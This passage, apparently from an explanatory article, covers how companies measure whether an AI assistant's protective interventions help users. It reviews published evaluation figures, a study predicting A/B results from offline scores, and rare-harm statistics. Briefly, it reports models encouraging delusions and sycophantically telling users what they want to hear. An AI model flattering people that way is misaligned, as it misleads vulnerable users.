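An assistant that rarely intervenes easily meets the requirement that $e(x)<1$, but its propensities may be so close to zero that the log provides little evidence about the effect of intervening more often. Evidence that an intervention has helped so far is therefore weak evidence that it would help everywhere. Supporting either claim also requires data on users' outcomes, which real logs seldom contain.

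### What companies have published about protective interventions

OpenAI's October 2025 statement covers crisis referrals, replies to delusional beliefs and reminders to take a break. The company estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. Because these estimates come from real traffic, they are evidence of how often the assistant behaves as intended. They measure replies, which fits OpenAI's conclusion that the model responds better. The statement gives no figures on how many users contacted a helpline, came to doubt a delusion or felt safer.

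The company also had clinicians compare replies from GPT-5 with those from the older GPT-4o. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5, depending on the subject. But the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which leaves considerable doubt about what counts as a good reply.

In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% with the old model to 92% with the new one. Part of such a gain can come from the choice of test cases. According to its technical addendum, OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. A new model that failed just as often overall, but in different conversations, would also score better than the old one on this test.

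In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations on those topics. When continuing real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. All the tests ran without the system prompt Claude has on Anthropic's website, so the rates apply to the model rather than the complete product. Anthropic explained when its banner with crisis resources appears, but did not report how many people used the resources or whether the banner made anyone more likely to seek help.

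To test how its models respond to delusions, Anthropic had one Claude model play a user and another grade the conversation. The newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on encouraging delusions and on *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. These scores again measure the models' replies, in this case to a simulated user.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows why a higher rate of correction isn't necessarily better. The models continued older real conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that users could experience this as excessive. The ideal rate is unknown because Anthropic did not choose the conversations specifically for needing correction. Judging which model did better would require knowing which left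 users better informed.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance" had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm where warning signs built up gradually, and by 39% where the signs were spread over several conversations. It did not give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

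There is even less evidence on break reminders. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. When the company introduced the reminders in August 2025, a reporter for 9to5Mac (2025) was sceptical, without seeing data, that they would work. The October statement mentions the reminders but gives no figures on whether users took a break. The company could easily test this by showing the reminder to a random half of eligible users and using its logs to compare how soon each half stopped. It would have to ask users later whether stopping did them any good.

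Independent researchers have also mostly measured replies. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes respond poorly to fiction and role play about suicide. In the systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for studies that follow people over time and measure how the replies affect clinical outcomes.

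Companies can do such research. In 2025, OpenAI published work on emotional uses of ChatGPT that combined usage data with controlled experiments. OpenAI reported a correlation between heavy daily use and worse outcomes, and pointed to controlled studies as the way to determine causes.

### Checking predictions against experiments

Experiments with users take time, so companies would like to predict their results from the assistant's replies. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Meta by comparing predictions made before a change reached users with the results of later A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version.

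They trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. Each new version of the assistant then replied to the same 4,832 saved conversations, and the classifier scored its replies. A formula fitted to past experiments converted the difference in scores into a predicted change in *engagement*, meaning how much people use the assistant, over seven days. The formula also used three other features, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

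The whole study included 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The most convincing test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had finalized the formula. Engagement changed significantly in 68 of these comparisons. The formula made 75 definite predictions, of which 58 were followed by a significant change in the predicted direction and 17 by no significant change.

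Li and colleagues summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real changes that the method found. The formula scored 81.1%, while the classifier alone scored 34.3% and got the direction wrong in 31 of its 72 predictions.

All 31 of these errors came from comparisons between models of different tiers, which suggests that a classifier trained on one assistant's logs can be badly misleading about a very different assistant. Adding the tier to the formula corrected this. Between models of the same tier, the formula scored 66.7% and the classifier alone 63.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that adjusts when its assistant gives warnings will usually be comparing two versions of the same model, so the more modest same-tier result is the relevant one. Several new versions also often share a control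 group, so the 113 comparisons are not all independent.

Even a perfect prediction of engagement would not show whether an intervention helps people. Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare, since someone may return because the first answer was useless. Protective interventions may well improve welfare while reducing engagement. A break reminder that works makes people less likely to return within six hours, and so does a referral that leads someone to talk to a friend instead of the assistant.

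Their procedure would still be worth copying with a better outcome measure. A company could run trials of several kinds of intervention, ask users a week later whether their problem was resolved, and check whether a score computed beforehand predicted the results. Until it has done so, a high score from an AI judge is not evidence that the replies helped users.

### No serious harm in 898 interventions

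Suppose that none of the 898 interventions in the invented log was followed by serious harm, such as a suicide attempt or a dangerous change of medication. It would be tempting to conclude that the intervention is safe. But if the true risk is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in $n$ interventions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

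$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

By the *rule of three*, the risk of serious harm from the 898 interventions could be as high as $3/898$, or 0.33%. That limit mainly describes high-risk conversations. For the 98 interventions in ordinary conversations, the limit is $3/98$, or 3.1%. At that risk, intervening in all 98,000 ordinary conversations would result in 3,000 cases of serious harm.

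| Interventions without any serious harm | Highest risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 98 | 3.1% |
| 898 | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

To rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000 in ordinary conversations, an analyst would need 30,000 interventions in such conversations, none of them harmful. The assistant now intervenes in about one in a thousand ordinary conversations, so reaching that number would take 30 million of them.

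The same arithmetic limits what a company can learn about rare replies. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% or more of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. Williams and colleagues required ten examples to notice a new kind of misbehaviour, so their threshold was also about 0.003%, even with about 700,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in their sample.

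The rule of three assumes that the analyst notices every case of harm. If only a share $s$ of cases appears in the log, the limit becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. If a third of cases were visible, the limit for ordinary conversations would rise from 3.1% to about 9%. Most serious harm after a crisis referral would happen when the person is no longer typing, so $s$ may be close to zero. In that case, the absence of recorded harm provides no useful limit.

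In high-risk conversations, some serious harm will occur whatever the assistant does, so the analyst has to compare rates. Suppose that 0.5% of high-risk users come to serious harm without an intervention and 1% with one. On average, the log would contain six cases among the 1,200 users without an intervention and eight among the 800 with one. The analyst would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding this difference statistically significant, even though the intervention doubles the risk. For an 80% chance, the analyst would need about 10,400 high-risk conversations, more than five times as many as the log contains.

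Logs are better at revealing harm than at ruling it out. If a user writes that a command the assistant suggested just deleted their files, that one conversation shows that the suggestion can do damage. A company should look for such cases, but finding none in a few hundred interventions is weak evidence of safety.

### What to report

When a company claims from its logs that an intervention helps, a reader needs five pieces of information to judge the claim. For the invented log, they might look like this:

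- The estimand, including the population and the outcome. Intervening in every high-risk conversation instead of none would raise the share of resolved problems by 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14. In a real log, the company should add how it measured the outcome and for how many users it was missing.
- The source of the propensities. Here they are known to be 40% and 0.1%. A real analysis should state whether the system stored them, or whether the analyst estimated them from new replies or a fitted classifier, and how well they matched the actual frequency of interventions in each risk class.
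- The effective sample size. For the policy of always intervening it is only 102. For high-risk conversations alone, all 800 interventions count equally. If the analyst capped any weights, the share of the total weight that this removed belongs here too.
- The contexts that the log does not support. The company should not extend the gain of 10 points to ordinary conversations, where the assistant hardly ever intervened.
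- A sensitivity analysis. A hidden reason that changed the odds of an intervention by a factor of 1.25 could account for the whole benefit in high-risk conversations. The company should say which possible reasons are missing from its records, such as deleted images or notes from earlier conversations, and why it believes their influence is weaker than that.
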